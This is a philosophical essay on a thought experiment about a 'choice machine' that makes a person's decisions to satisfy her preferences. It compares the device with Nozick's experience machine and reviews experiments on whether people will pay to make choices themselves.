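# Should a Machine That Satisfies Your Preferences Run Your Life? A Thought Experiment About the Value of Choice

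## The two machines and the terms of the question

The choice machine is an imagined device in ethics and the theory of rationality that makes a person's choices for them so as to satisfy their preferences in the real world. Philosophers use such machines to find out what people care about. Each machine removes one thing from a life and leaves the rest in place, and readers ask themselves whether they would miss it. The best known appears in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which describes a device that gives people any experiences they like, though nothing they experience is real. The choice machine removes choosing instead of reality. By stipulation, it satisfies its user's preferences at least as well as the user would, so someone who turns it down can't be objecting to the results. Many people would still turn it down, and one can try to argue from their refusal that rational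 agents value choice for its own sake.

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is a structural engineer. On an ordinary Thursday, she gets up at ten to seven because the machine has calculated that she likes an unhurried breakfast slightly more than another half hour in bed. At work, it assigns her to a footbridge project rather than a hospital car park. She would have chosen the footbridge herself after a week of indecision, but the machine also has her raise a doubt about the drainage that she would probably have kept to herself. At lunch she rings Tom, an old friend she has been meaning to call for a month. The machine selects that day because Tom has had bad news and Ruth would want to be the one who rang. In the evening it declines a party invitation for her, and she cooks fish for her brother and his children.

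The bridge is real, the call really comforts Tom, and the fish is good. Ruth draws the bridge, talks to Tom and fries the fish herself, but she never weighs the footbridge against the car park and picks one.

Remi Martin's short story *The Freedom Machine* (2021) describes a similar device. A computer program called the Infinity System whispers the best choice to a woman named Kiki, who has followed its advice for years. Kiki could presumably ignore the whisper. Ruth's machine makes the decision itself rather than advising her, and she carries it out.

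### Nozick's machines

In Nozick's experience machine, neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached. The 1974 version, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, leaves users a fair amount of choice. They pick two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick asked instead whether to enter for the rest of one's life, and he specifically mentioned the loss of choice. He thought a person inside would make no choices, and certainly no free ones, and that the things people want to be real include "our actually (and freely) choosing, not merely the appearance of that".

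A person may refuse the tank to avoid several losses at once. In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons for staying out. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone long in the tank is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine limits them to a reality no deeper than what people can construct.

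He then imagined two more machines. A transformation machine would turn its users into the sort of people they'd like to be. This answers the objection about character, but he was sure that nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. Because people might also want to make a difference in the world, he added a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced and adds the user's share to any joint activity. He didn't pursue the details further, and remarked that what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

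The result machine is much less famous than the tank and much closer to the choice machine, since both deliver real results. If Ruth had a result machine, the footbridge would go up just as it would have if she had worked on it, but she would do none of the work. A choice machine would make the decisions and leave her to do the drawing. The standard of success also differs, because a result machine reproduces what its user would have brought about, presumably including mistakes, whereas a choice machine can do better.

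Nozick's own passages contain no machine that only decides, but comparing the choice machine with his experience machine helps explain what each one keeps. The experience machine keeps the way a life feels from the inside but removes the world that the feelings are about, and people in the tank don't know they are there. The choice machine keeps the world, the user's actions in it and the user's preferences. It also involves no deception, since Ruth knows that she isn't choosing.

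Nozick was tentative about what the machines leave out. Perhaps, he wrote, people want to live "(an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". The tank prevents both parts of this, living one's own life and being in contact with reality. Richard Kraut (2024), discussing the case in the Tanner Lectures, also takes the two together. He argues that people in the tank would only take in experiences passively, and that they do better to live their own lives, which no machine can do for them, and to keep in touch with something outside their own heads.

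The choice machine separates the two parts. Ruth is in contact with reality all day, so if her life still lacks something, what is missing has to do with who is living it. Nozick offers little argument for that part on its own. In 1974 he says only that he finds it disturbing for a machine to live our lives for us, and that this connects with questions about free will.

### The terms

A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be, whether or not the person knows or feels it. If Ruth wants Tom to get well, and he moves abroad and gets well without her ever hearing of it, her preference is satisfied. A person can also feel satisfied when their preferences are not. Nozick's 1989 chapter describes someone who takes pride in artistic work that friends and critics only pretend to admire, whose apparently faithful mate has secret affairs, and whose apparently loving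 children detest him. He feels splendid, but he wanted the admiration and the love to be real, so he has almost nothing of what he wanted in the parts of his life he cares about most.

To value something for its own sake is to care about it apart from what it leads to. Ruth, for example, wants her brother's children to be happy, and would find it odd to be asked what their happiness was good for. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to, and it is usually the only value a dental appointment has. Many things have both kinds of value, which is part of why choosing is hard to classify. Choosing plainly gets people things they want, and the dispute is over whether they would still care about it if it didn't. In *Freedom consequentialism*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Daniel McKay (2013) complained that classical utilitarianism, with its focus on happiness, dismisses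 the other things that people value for their own sake.

The fact that someone values a thing doesn't establish that it deserves to be valued. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses wealth as an example. Most people value wealth, perhaps as a means to other things, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't value it is making a mistake.

People have autonomy when they run their own lives by their own values and choices. A woman who leaves the family firm to train as a nurse, because nursing is what matters to her, exercises autonomy even if she turns out to be a mediocre nurse. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, quote a similar definition of positive liberty, as taking control of one's life. The choice machine poses a problem for definitions like these because it separates values from choices,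 which normally go together. It follows Ruth's preferences faithfully, so her life runs by her values but not by her choices.

A narrower notion comes from McKay's *Freedom consequentialism primer* (2024), which summarises a moral theory that judges actions by whether their consequences protect freedom. The primer defines freedom as the ability of free, rational agents to understand and make their own choices, meaning choices about their own mind, body and property. McKay picked this measure because it leaves no moral agent out. There might be whole planets of rational beings who cannot feel happiness, and a theory that counts only happiness would seem to ignore them. But any free, rational agent can, by definition, choose and understand its reasons for choosing.

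The primer doesn't mention either machine, but its argument helps clarify the question they raise. McKay argues that every rational agent can choose, which leaves open whether every rational agent cares about choosing for its own sake. An agent might have the ability and gladly never use it.

The primer also distinguishes choices from preferences. Suppose a great artist wants to burn a work that he painted and still owns, and everyone else in the world would prefer that he didn't. On McKay's theory, their preferences don't count against burning it, because the choice belongs to him alone. A theory based on preferences would have to take everyone's disappointment into account.

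### Why a preference theory rejects one machine and accepts the other

Preference theories of well-being, also called desire-satisfaction theories, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this perhaps the most popular theory of well-being. Part of its appeal is that it satisfies what the philosopher Peter Railton called resonance, the requirement that what is good for someone must connect with what that person values. By contrast, a theory that simply lists the good things in life seems to allow that something could benefit you even if you didn't care about it at all.

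Such a theory easily explains what is wrong with the tank. Someone who wants to write a novel, and not merely to seem to write one, doesn't write one in the tank. That desire goes unsatisfied however pleasant the illusion is, so the person's life goes worse.

But this result depends on what the person wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that while most people in surveys refuse the tank, a minority would like to plug in, and a standard preference theory implies that their lives would be better inside. If someone's desires concern only their own states of mind, the theory gives the same answers as one on which only experience matters. A subjective variant of the theory requires only that people believe they are getting what they want, and the tank can easily produce that belief.

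For this reason, Nozick did not base his objection on preferences. He held that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. In 1989 he rejected the idea that the experience machine's defect is its failure to give people whatever they desire, since that would make getting whatever you desire the primary standard. Nozick and the preference theorist mostly agree in objecting to the experience machine, so the difference between them matters little there. It matters more with the choice machine, because the preference theorist seems to have no objection left.

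Let S(own) be the degree to which Ruth's preferences about results come true if she makes her own choices, and S(machine) the degree to which they come true if the machine makes them. By stipulation, S(machine) ≥ S(own). According to a preference theory applied to those preferences, Ruth's life goes better the higher S is, and nothing else affects how well it goes. Her life therefore goes at least as well with the machine as without it. If the machine does strictly better, she has a reason to accept it and none to refuse. If the two are exactly equal, the theory permits either choice, though she seems to have no reason to insist on refusing.

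The argument covers preferences about results. Ruth may also want to make the choice herself, and whether the machine must satisfy that preference too is a separate and hard question.

The machine also needs a rule for which of Ruth's preferences to follow. *AI Wellbeing* mentions someone who wants to eat a pie even though eating it would not make their life any better. A common solution is to idealise, counting only what a version of you who knew all the relevant facts would advise you to want. This seems to favour the machine. Ruth is not fully informed and the machine may well be, so it would be better placed than she is to work out what the informed Ruth would advise.

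McKay resists this move. In the primer's discussion of how to rank different freedoms, McKay favors people's actual choices over the ones they would make if they were smarter or thought for longer. On that view, even a perfectly accurate prediction of what an ideal Ruth would choose could not replace the real Ruth's own decision. The machine's design doesn't settle this disagreement, and the simplest course is to keep it out of the main case by supposing that Ruth wants the same things, pies included, that she would want if she learned the facts.

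### The stipulations

Refusing the machine is evidence that choosing has value only if people refuse because they would lose the chance to choose, and not because the machine has some other defect. The thought experiment therefore needs several conditions to rule out other defects.

The machine never misreads Ruth's preferences, miscalculates or breaks down. Readers find this sort of condition hard to keep to. In one survey on the experience machine, cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused to use it seemed to disregard some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might malfunction. That worry is irrelevant to the value of choosing, though it would be sensible with any real device.

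Ruth's machine also has no hidden agenda. It serves no company or government, and it has no ends beyond hers. Similarly, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines in Nozick's 1989 version. In the film *The Matrix*, by contrast, the machines have conquered and enslaved humanity, so someone who pictures the film is reacting to captivity and exploitation. Ruth's machine also leaves her preferences as it finds them, apart from the ordinary changes that come with living. Otherwise it could succeed simply by making her want whatever was going to happen anyway.

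The machine's results are real, and they extend over a whole life. Nozick observed that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the total were the same, and that they would give up some total happiness to have it increase over time. If Ruth is like that, a machine that made each Thursday as good as possible without regard to their order would fail her.

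The alternative to the machine is an ordinary life that goes reasonably well. Nozick ruled out comparing the tank with a life of torture, since almost anyone would choose almost anything over torture. The choice machine needs the same restriction, because it might appeal strongly to somebody whose own decisions keep ending in disaster. It also helps to suppose that Ruth is the only user. If Tom had a machine too, the two devices might have to bargain over who phoned whom, and the case would become one about conflicts between people.

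The last question is whether Ruth can switch the machine off. In Nozick's 1974 version, users came out every two years, and some people in the survey said they refused the machine because coming out would be depressing. In his 1989 version, users stayed in for life, but he did not object to temporary use, which might teach a person something or change them for the better.

The choice machine raises a deeper problem, because whether to keep using it is itself a choice. A machine that made all of Ruth's choices would make that one too, so she could never revoke the arrangement. A revocable choice machine must therefore leave that one decision to her. She is then still choosing all day, in a thin sense, by not switching the machine off.

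The primer's definition of freedom seems to treat the two versions very differently. In a forum thread about the primer, McKay, posting as Dan, held that people who constrain their own choices are in most cases no less free in the way that matters morally. Someone who decides to read a book is as able as before to understand and make the choices that belong to them. By that test, Ruth keeps her freedom if she has a working switch, even if she never makes another decision about bridges or dinner. Without a switch she has lost that ability, although she gave it up freely.

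A switch may be worth less in practice than this suggests. In Martin's story, the Infinity System breaks and is sent away for repair. Kiki has to make her own choices for a few days, after years in which following the whisper had become second nature. Metaphysician Undercover argued against McKay in the thread that a person who acts from habit has less freedom, because habit guides decisions when people don't stop to deliberate. McKay replied that having a bad habit is, in most circumstances, morally irrelevant. The thought experiment can stipulate that Ruth's switch stays easy to use and that she never loses the ability to make decisions, but that is somewhat hard to believe of anyone who hasn't made one in twenty years.

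The two versions test for different things. A person who refuses only the irrevocable machine may only want the final say. A person who also refuses the revocable one, knowing that the switch works and that using it would never improve the results, must care about something in choosing itself, or about something the stipulations failed to rule out.

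## The argument from refusing the machine to valuing choice

Suppose Ruth refuses even the machine she could switch off. Getting from her refusal, and the refusals of people like her, to a claim about every rational agent takes five premises.

1. People, or most of them, would refuse the choice machine.
2. The machine gives them everything else they want.
3. Their refusal is not a mistake.
4. The best explanation of the refusal is that they value choosing for its own sake.
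5. What holds of them in this respect holds of any rational agent.

Together, these claims support the conclusion that every rational agent values choosing for its own sake. They don't entail it, because the best available explanation can still be false.

### What kind of claim each premise makes

Premise 1 is a psychological claim that predicts what people would do if offered the machine. It fails if most of them would accept. Experiments on whether people will pay to make a decision themselves bear directly on it, but findings about the experience machine suggest some caution about relying on counts of how many people refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of the participants in Weijers's test of the 1974 version were against plugging in, as were 71% in Hindriks and Douven's test of a shorter version. Goldman (2022), however, describes the evidence as an almost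 even split.

An even split over the choice machine would also damage premise 5, because defenders of the argument would have to explain why so many people accept. Perhaps those people value choosing but value better results more. That explanation works only if the machine does better than they would. If it exactly matched their own record, anyone who cared even slightly about choosing would have a reason to refuse. A machine that only matches their record is therefore a more sensitive test of whether people care about choosing at all, while one that does much better tests how much they care.

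Premise 2 is a stipulation, so no experiment can refute it, but it can still fail if the story is incoherent. The word "else" raises this problem. Say Ruth owes her brother an apology. The machine can pick the day and the words, and she can mean every one of them. But perhaps she wants to give him an apology that she decided to make. Then one of the results she wants includes a choice, and the machine can't deliver it. Counting that loss as part of losing choice keeps the premise true, but then choosing covers much more than picking between footbridges and car parks.

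The stipulation also has no effect if readers imagine a different machine when they answer. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. The encyclopedia reports that in Löhr's study of the experience machine, failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. It is also hard to say what counts as a failure. Weijers attributed answers such as "the machine seems scary or unnatural" to overactive imagination, but the encyclopedia objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out of the machine.

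The choice machine can cause the same confusion. If Ruth says it would be creepy to have a machine pick her friends' birthday presents, she may object to the machine or to not picking the presents herself. To find out which, one could ask her again with the machine replaced by a wise, discreet and equally infallible aunt.

Premise 3 is normative, and people can be mistaken in more than one way. Ruth may have misunderstood the offer, or she may dread signing, like someone who wants to visit another continent but is afraid of the flight. A few questions would probably reveal either problem. But she may also understand the offer perfectly, feel calm, and care about something that isn't worth caring about, and questioning her can't settle whether it is worth caring about.

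Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, face this difficulty when they set out the experience machine argument. They grant that people can care about the wrong things, but reply that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage. Their standard is what matters to "the vast majority of reasonable people", which they call arbitrary but useful. This seems a fair reply, but it means that premise 3 rests on a presumption in favour of the people who refuse, which a good enough argument against them could overturn.

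Premise 4 offers an explanation of the refusal, so it would fail if another explanation fit equally well. The obvious rival is that people hold on to choosing even where it is no longer useful, because it has nearly always been useful. Silverstein offered a similar explanation for the experience machine, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the tank. As the encyclopedia points out, this assumes that only pleasure motivates people, and their refusal looks like evidence that other things do too.

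Hewitt's worry is harder to answer. Thought experiments draw out people's reactions before they reflect, and reflecting afterwards may not show them where those reactions came from. If Hewitt is right, Ruth can sincerely say that she simply wants to choose and still be wrong about why she refused.

Premise 5 is a universal claim, so one counterexample would refute it. An agent that ranks outcomes, doesn't care who brings them about, and makes no error in reasoning would be one. Further refusals, however many, would add little support for the premise, because they would all come from humans and the premise covers every agent.

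Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. Goldman holds that plugging into the experience machine and refusing it can each be rational, depending on the central desires of the person choosing. (Goldman is arguing against Nozick and against Kraut's earlier argument that plugging in would be prudent, since only experiences count for a person's welfare.) If the same is true of the choice machine, premise 3 is easy to defend, because Ruth wants to run her own life and so it is rational for her to refuse. But then someone with different desires could accept the machine just as rationally, and premise 5 would be false.

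One could save both premises by arguing that choosing matters whatever a person desires, as Nozick held about contact with reality. But this already assumes that choice is valuable, so refusing the machine adds little support for that conclusion.

### Three conclusions

Three conclusions are easy to confuse here: that people value choice, that choice is valuable, and that every rational agent must value choice.

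If a keen crossword solver refuses a pen that fills in every answer correctly, that is decent evidence that she values solving the puzzle and doesn't just want a full grid. It isn't evidence that solving crosswords is valuable, because people get attached to pointless things. To show that it is valuable, one would need a reason to care about it, perhaps that it exercises a skill worth having. Even if there is such a reason, her neighbour, who finds crosswords tedious, is not irrational. To show that he must value them, one would have to find a mistake in his thinking, and there doesn't seem to be one.

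The claim that people value choice needs premises 1, 2 and 4, plus enough of premise 3 to rule out misunderstanding and nerves. The claim that choice is valuable also needs a step from what people care about to what is worth caring about. The encyclopedia describes two versions of this step for the experience machine. The first deduces that reality is valuable in itself from the premise that most reasonable people value it for its own sake. This is invalid because it goes straight from how people are to how they ought to be. The better version is another inference to the best explanation, in which the value of reality explains why so many people care about it.

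The argument combines two explanations. People refuse the machine because they value choice, and they value choice because it is valuable. If the first explanation had a 70% chance of being right, and the second had a 70% chance given the first, the chance that both were right would be 49%. The second also has rivals. People who insisted on running their own affairs may have done better over the generations and passed the trait on, in which case their descendants would care about choosing whether or not it was worth caring about. Philosophers also dispute the value of choice directly. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, challenges the standard liberal claim that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake.

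The last conclusion, about every rational agent, requires showing that indifference to choosing would be a failure of reason. Crosswords are a hobby, whereas every agent has to choose, so a defender might say that the crossword comparison is unfair. But every human being also has to digest, and few of us value digestion for its own sake.

### How much a refusal can show

We can run the preference theorist's argument backwards, starting from Ruth's refusal. If Ruth judged how well her life goes only by S, the degree to which her preferences about results come true, she would have no reason to refuse. But she does refuse. If she is acting on a real preference and isn't making a mistake, her judgement must depend on something besides S, which we can call X.

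This reasoning doesn't show what X is. X might be weighing the alternatives, merely having them, being responsible for what happens, not depending on a device, or learning from her own decisions what sort of person she is.

Nozick drew an equally modest conclusion in 1974, that something matters to us in addition to experience. To find out what, he kept altering the machine. Perhaps people refuse the tank because its experiences would have nothing to do with what they are like, so he imagined a tank that provides only experiences possible for the sort of person inside. He didn't think this removed the objection. In 1989 he considered whether the trouble was being alone in one's illusion, and imagined everybody in the same tank with a shared one. He thought this might be less objectionable, but that it was still objectionable. Each alteration eliminates one candidate for X if people still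 refuse, but we can't tell from this method when the list is complete, and Nozick himself wondered whether searching for further separate functions was misguided.

He did use the negative result to argue that, until somebody works out what else matters to people and shows that it doesn't apply to animals, we have no good grounds for treating an animal's feelings as the sole constraint on how we treat it. That argument works without identifying X, but a theory about the value of choice has to identify X as choice. The choice machine leaves fewer candidates for X than the tank does, because Ruth keeps the real world, her friends and her own actions, but premise 4 still has to rule out the rest.

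### A moral theory built on choice

If the argument succeeded, it would ground moral theories based on choice, such as McKay's freedom consequentialism, in something every rational agent already cares about. Freedom consequentialism measures the value of consequences by freedom in the primer's sense, which is people's ability to understand and make the choices that are theirs. On this theory, stealing a car is bad because it takes choices away from the owner. Pulling someone away from an alligator is good because it protects that person's choice to go on living, even if the rescuer's own choice has no value.

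In the primer, McKay adds that we should protect this kind of freedom rather than promote it, so acquiring more property to make choices about is not a moral gain. A tiger or a virus can violate this freedom just as a murderer can. McKay counts an action as good if its consequences are better than what would happen if the agent's mind went blank at that moment.

Comparing freedoms over different things is harder. McKay asks how to choose between saving one person's life and restoring five people's sight. The primer's preferred method is to ask everyone affected what risk of death they would accept to get their sight back. If everyone's limit is 20%, one life counts for as much as the sight of five people. If it is 10%, one life counts for as much as the sight of ten. The method doesn't work if they disagree about the risk, and McKay offered a prize of 10,000 New Zealand dollars for a solution.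 In the abstract for a July 2026 conference talk, McKay (2026) promises to demonstrate that freedom can be weighed well enough for the theory's calculations.

McKay makes the theory universal for reasons that don't involve anyone refusing a machine. *A new normative theory and a PhD thesis* (Dan, 2016), posted under McKay's forum name, starts from the claim that if there is an objective morality, there is a way that persons ought to be or act. *In defence of freedom consequentialism* (McKay, 2017) then ties value to the faculties of understanding and choosing. All persons, and only persons, have both. *10k Philosophy challenge* (McKay, 2024) calls the method "inference to the best measure of value", which means listing what a moral theory has to do, including apply to every moral agent, and picking the measure that fits best.

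Agustino, a critic in the 2016 thread, asked why freedom should have priority when it is only one human potentiality among many. McKay replied that what makes us matter is being persons, not being human, but this doesn't explain why freedom should have priority. The requirement that a measure of value cover every person rules out happiness, but it doesn't single out choice, because any person can presumably also form beliefs and recognise reasons. McKay claimed only that freedom is the best candidate, not that there is a necessary link. McKay also regards moral intuitions as largely unreliable, which weakens the extra support that refusing the choice machine, itself an intuition, might give the theory.

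McKay also doesn't hold that every rational agent values choice. Posting as Dan, McKay wrote that the theory concerns what matters morally "whether or not we care about it". In another thread, McKay conceded that a rational agent may not care about other people's freedom, and added that if people fail to care about what is moral, so much the worse for them. Another poster, Count Timothy von Icarus, countered that if people can understand an objective theory of goodness and reasonably answer that this goodness isn't good for them, so much the worse for the theory. That answer would be harder to give if every rational agent valued choosing, although valuing one's own choices is not the same as valuing everyone else's.

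Under freedom consequentialism, Ruth doesn't have to refuse the machine. In a discussion of habits and constraints, Dan gives the example of someone choosing to chop off their own leg. This rules out many later choices, but the person chooses to give those up, and so exercises their freedom rather than losing it to someone else. By the same reasoning, Ruth would do nothing wrong by handing her decisions to the machine if she understood what she was giving up. Installing it in her without asking would violate her freedom, even if every Thursday afterwards went exactly as she would have wished.

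## What experiments show about people's wish to choose

The argument from refusing the machine combines a prediction that most people would turn it down with the claim that they wouldn't be making a mistake. Experiments are relevant to both. Economists have asked people to pay to make a small decision themselves, and philosophers have described experience machines to students, changing one detail at a time. Neither kind of experiment offers anyone a machine like Ruth's, so applying the results to the choice machine requires further argument.

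### Paying to choose

People normally have a practical reason to decide for themselves, because they know what they like. To test whether they also value choosing for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove that reason. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) did this in *Choosing (not) to choose* by having people choose between options they liked equally.

Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a bigger prize, which a program changed from round to round. If someone picked A when the bigger prize was 2,200 points and B when it was 2,400, the program would try a prize in between. It continued until it had found roughly the prize at which that person liked both lotteries equally. It also included questions to identify people who gave inconsistent answers.

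Participants then saw lottery A next to their own matched version of B. They could pick one themselves or let an anonymous stranger pick for them, and the stranger earned the same fee either way. The price of keeping the choice varied over ten rounds, and in some rounds it was negative, so participants received a bonus for choosing.

Let U be the value of either lottery to the participant, p the price of choosing, and d the extra value the participant gets from choosing in person. Someone who chooses gets U + d − p, while someone who delegates gets U, whichever lottery the stranger picks. Choosing is therefore worthwhile as long as p is less than d, so the highest price a person will accept measures d. For a person who cares only about results, d is zero, so that person will delegate if choosing has any price and choose if it comes with any bonus.

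The stranger here is like a choice machine that exactly matches its user's own record. The 1,422 participants, recruited online, would pay an average of 67 points to choose for themselves, which is about 5% of what the lottery was worth and less than seven pence. But participants differed a lot, both in this sample and in two smaller ones.

| Participants, and who else could choose | Would pay to choose | Price of zero | Would pay not to choose | Average price in points |
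|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,422 online, a stranger | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 |
| The 696 most consistent of these | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76 |
| 123 students in a laboratory, a stranger | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 |
| 195 online, a coin toss | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 |

In the main sample, people who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14% of the lottery's value to do so. Those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 9% to avoid choosing. The median price was 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's value.

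The method works only if participants didn't mind which lottery they got, and this seems to have been true. Of the 743 who kept the choice and then had to pick, 49.3% took lottery A. Freundt and colleagues also estimated how much participants might still have gained from choosing because the lotteries were imprecisely matched. For reasonably consistent participants, it was about 1% of the lottery's value. If participants had been worried about the stranger's judgement, those who said they trusted others less would presumably have paid more to choose, but they didn't.

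These figures suggest that a narrow majority would refuse a choice machine that only matched their own record, compared with the 84% who stayed out of Nozick's tank in Weijers's test. A machine that did better would probably win many of them over. Half of the people who would pay to choose had a price of 136 points or less, which is about a tenth of the lottery's value. So only about 27% of the whole sample would pay more than that, and a delegate who reliably added a tenth to the payout might persuade nearly three-quarters of them. (This assumes that missing out on a gain feels the same as paying a price. If it hurts less, more people would hold out.)

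But a finding about one lottery may not hold for a whole life. Freundt and colleagues point out that if choosing is like other goods, people may value an extra choice less when they already have plenty. The participants had presumably made many other choices that day, such as what to eat and whom to call. Ruth would lose all of those decisions at once, and keeping the last few might be worth far more to her than 5% of their results.

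In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had previously measured the value of a broader right, the right to make decisions in a project-selection task that affected other people as well as the decision maker. They inferred this value from how participants evaluated the monetary consequences of different outcomes, rather than asking for a price directly. The premium they found was larger than the one for choosing a lottery. Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference to their own design, which isolates a single motive and does more to exclude others, such as a dislike of not knowing the odds.

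This makes the larger premium weaker evidence about the choice machine. A person who keeps a decision that affects a colleague may want to choose, may want power over the colleague, or may not know what the colleague would do. Ruth is certain that her machine will serve her preferences, and it gives nobody else power over her.

### Strangers, coins and algorithms

People may pay to choose because they like choosing or because they dislike having somebody else choose for them. The price they pay reflects only the difference between the two situations, so it can't be used to separate these reasons. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average price fell by half. Among the 97 most consistent participants, it was about 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

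So much of what people paid in the main experiment was probably to keep another person from deciding for them. Ruth's machine isn't a person, but it isn't quite like a coin either, because it considers her options and picks one for a reason. Freundt and colleagues also note that a person who decides to toss a coin might see that as a way of choosing.

Some people might resist the machine more than they would resist a stranger. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid using an algorithm even when they believe it decides better than humans do. Bloom and Paul also cite cases in which people don't show this aversion. People may turn down an algorithm because they distrust it or because they want to stay in control, and an experiment has to tell these motives apart. The coin helps because nobody can suspect a coin of misunderstanding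 them. Another method would be to offer people two versions of the same algorithm, one that only makes a recommendation and one that makes a decision they can't overrule. People who distrust the algorithm should have little use for either version, whereas people who want control should welcome the recommendation and refuse the decision.

Bloom and Paul expect something like the second pattern. They tell a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making and suggests that she weight the pros and cons and add them up. She shouts that this is serious. Bloom and Paul point out that the joke wouldn't work if the friend had offered to talk through a list with her. People happily consult hotel ratings, survival statistics and new parents, as long as they make the final decision themselves.

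People believe ratings and lists are useful but still won't let them settle the matter, so Paul and Bloom don't think doubts about usefulness explain the discomfort. They suggest two other explanations. People may want control over the decision, which they can exercise for foolish reasons, such as picking a hotel because its name recalls a honeymoon. They may also want a kind of authenticity, which requires imagining what it would be like to live with each option. Bloom thinks people would accept an AI's calculations if they kept the final say, while Paul doubts they would be satisfied without imagining the options for themselves. Ruth's machine removes both her final say and her need to imagine the alternatives, so Bloom and Paul should both expect people to find it uncomfortable.

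Discomfort with the machine could still be a mistake. Bloom and Paul imagine a website that picks better books for you than you do, so you end up happier and learn more. They say that if happiness is your goal, you should let it choose, and that insisting on control would in a sense be perverse. This is a problem for the claim that people who refuse the machine aren't mistaken, but only if those people want nothing from choosing a book except a good read.

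Bloom and Paul also think that the discomfort is mostly about important decisions. They cite a study by Keren and Teigen in which people were uneasy about tossing a coin to decide whose life to save but didn't mind tossing one to decide the order of authors on a paper. If they are right, an experiment with lotteries worth a pound or two will understate how strongly people would resist handing over decisions about their jobs and marriages.

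### Status quo bias

Everyone who considers the choice machine already makes their own decisions, so some of those who refuse it may just be keeping what they have. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. For example, someone with this bias might keep paying for a phone contract that they would never sign up for today. If the bias explains why people refuse the machine, they are making a mistake, and their refusal has little to do with choosing.

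Felipe De Brigard tested for the bias by reversing Nozick's case. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you'd like to be unplugged.

The answers depended heavily on what real life would be like. When it meant a maximum-security prison, 87% of participants preferred to stay in the machine. When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, 50% did. A more neutral version emphasised how different real life would be from the life they knew, and 59% stayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but this figure comes from the prison version, where 3 of 24 people chose it. The Monaco result is stronger evidence against the view that nearly everyone cares a lot about reality, because half of the participants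 wouldn't leave the machine even for a rich and pleasant life.

Weijers (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. Reversing the case doesn't remove the bias, which then favours staying in the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, therefore tried to balance the bias. Students read about a stranger called Boris who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences had come from the machine. When asked which life he should now choose permanently, 54.5% of the students chose the machine, compared with the 16% who would plug into Nozick's.

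Removing the status quo explains part of this change, but the new case also asks about a stranger and makes the machine's advantages more vivid. An earlier round of the study gives a better estimate of the status quo's effect, about 12 percentage points. In that round, 60% of the students who read about a half-and-half life recommended the machine, compared with 48% of those who read a version without that history.

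Weijers also reworded the case between the two rounds. Students in the earlier round read that people inside the machine still made autonomous decisions, while those in the later round read that it only felt that way. Support for the machine fell from about 60% to 54.5%. With groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be chance, and the students came from different years and partly different courses. Still, if they had cared a great deal about whether Boris really made his own decisions, we might have expected a bigger drop.

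Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives weren't equally enjoyable. People may value reality and still think a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be just as happy either way, and more than 90% said he should choose reality. The difference between the two versions resembles the difference between a choice machine that chooses better than its user and one that chooses only as well.

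The encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this, and reported that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. What philosophers call the freebie problem is more serious. Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even a person who thought there was only a 1% chance that reality mattered would have had a reason to recommend it. The result therefore shows which life people favour but not how strongly. Freundt and colleagues avoid this problem because their participants had to pay to choose, and a person who thinks that choosing is almost certainly worthless won't pay 14% of a lottery's value for it.

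People may also stay where they are for reasons other than bias. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith has argued that people may want to keep their existing relationships, which would be rational. In De Brigard's story, a person who unplugs loses everyone they know. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions risk aversion, which could make someone turn down any unfamiliar life, no matter who makes the choices in it.

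### A reversed choice machine

We could apply De Brigard's method to the choice machine by changing Ruth's story. Suppose she has always believed she makes her own decisions, and then learns that a machine has been making them all along and has satisfied her preferences at least as well as she would have. Does she switch it off?

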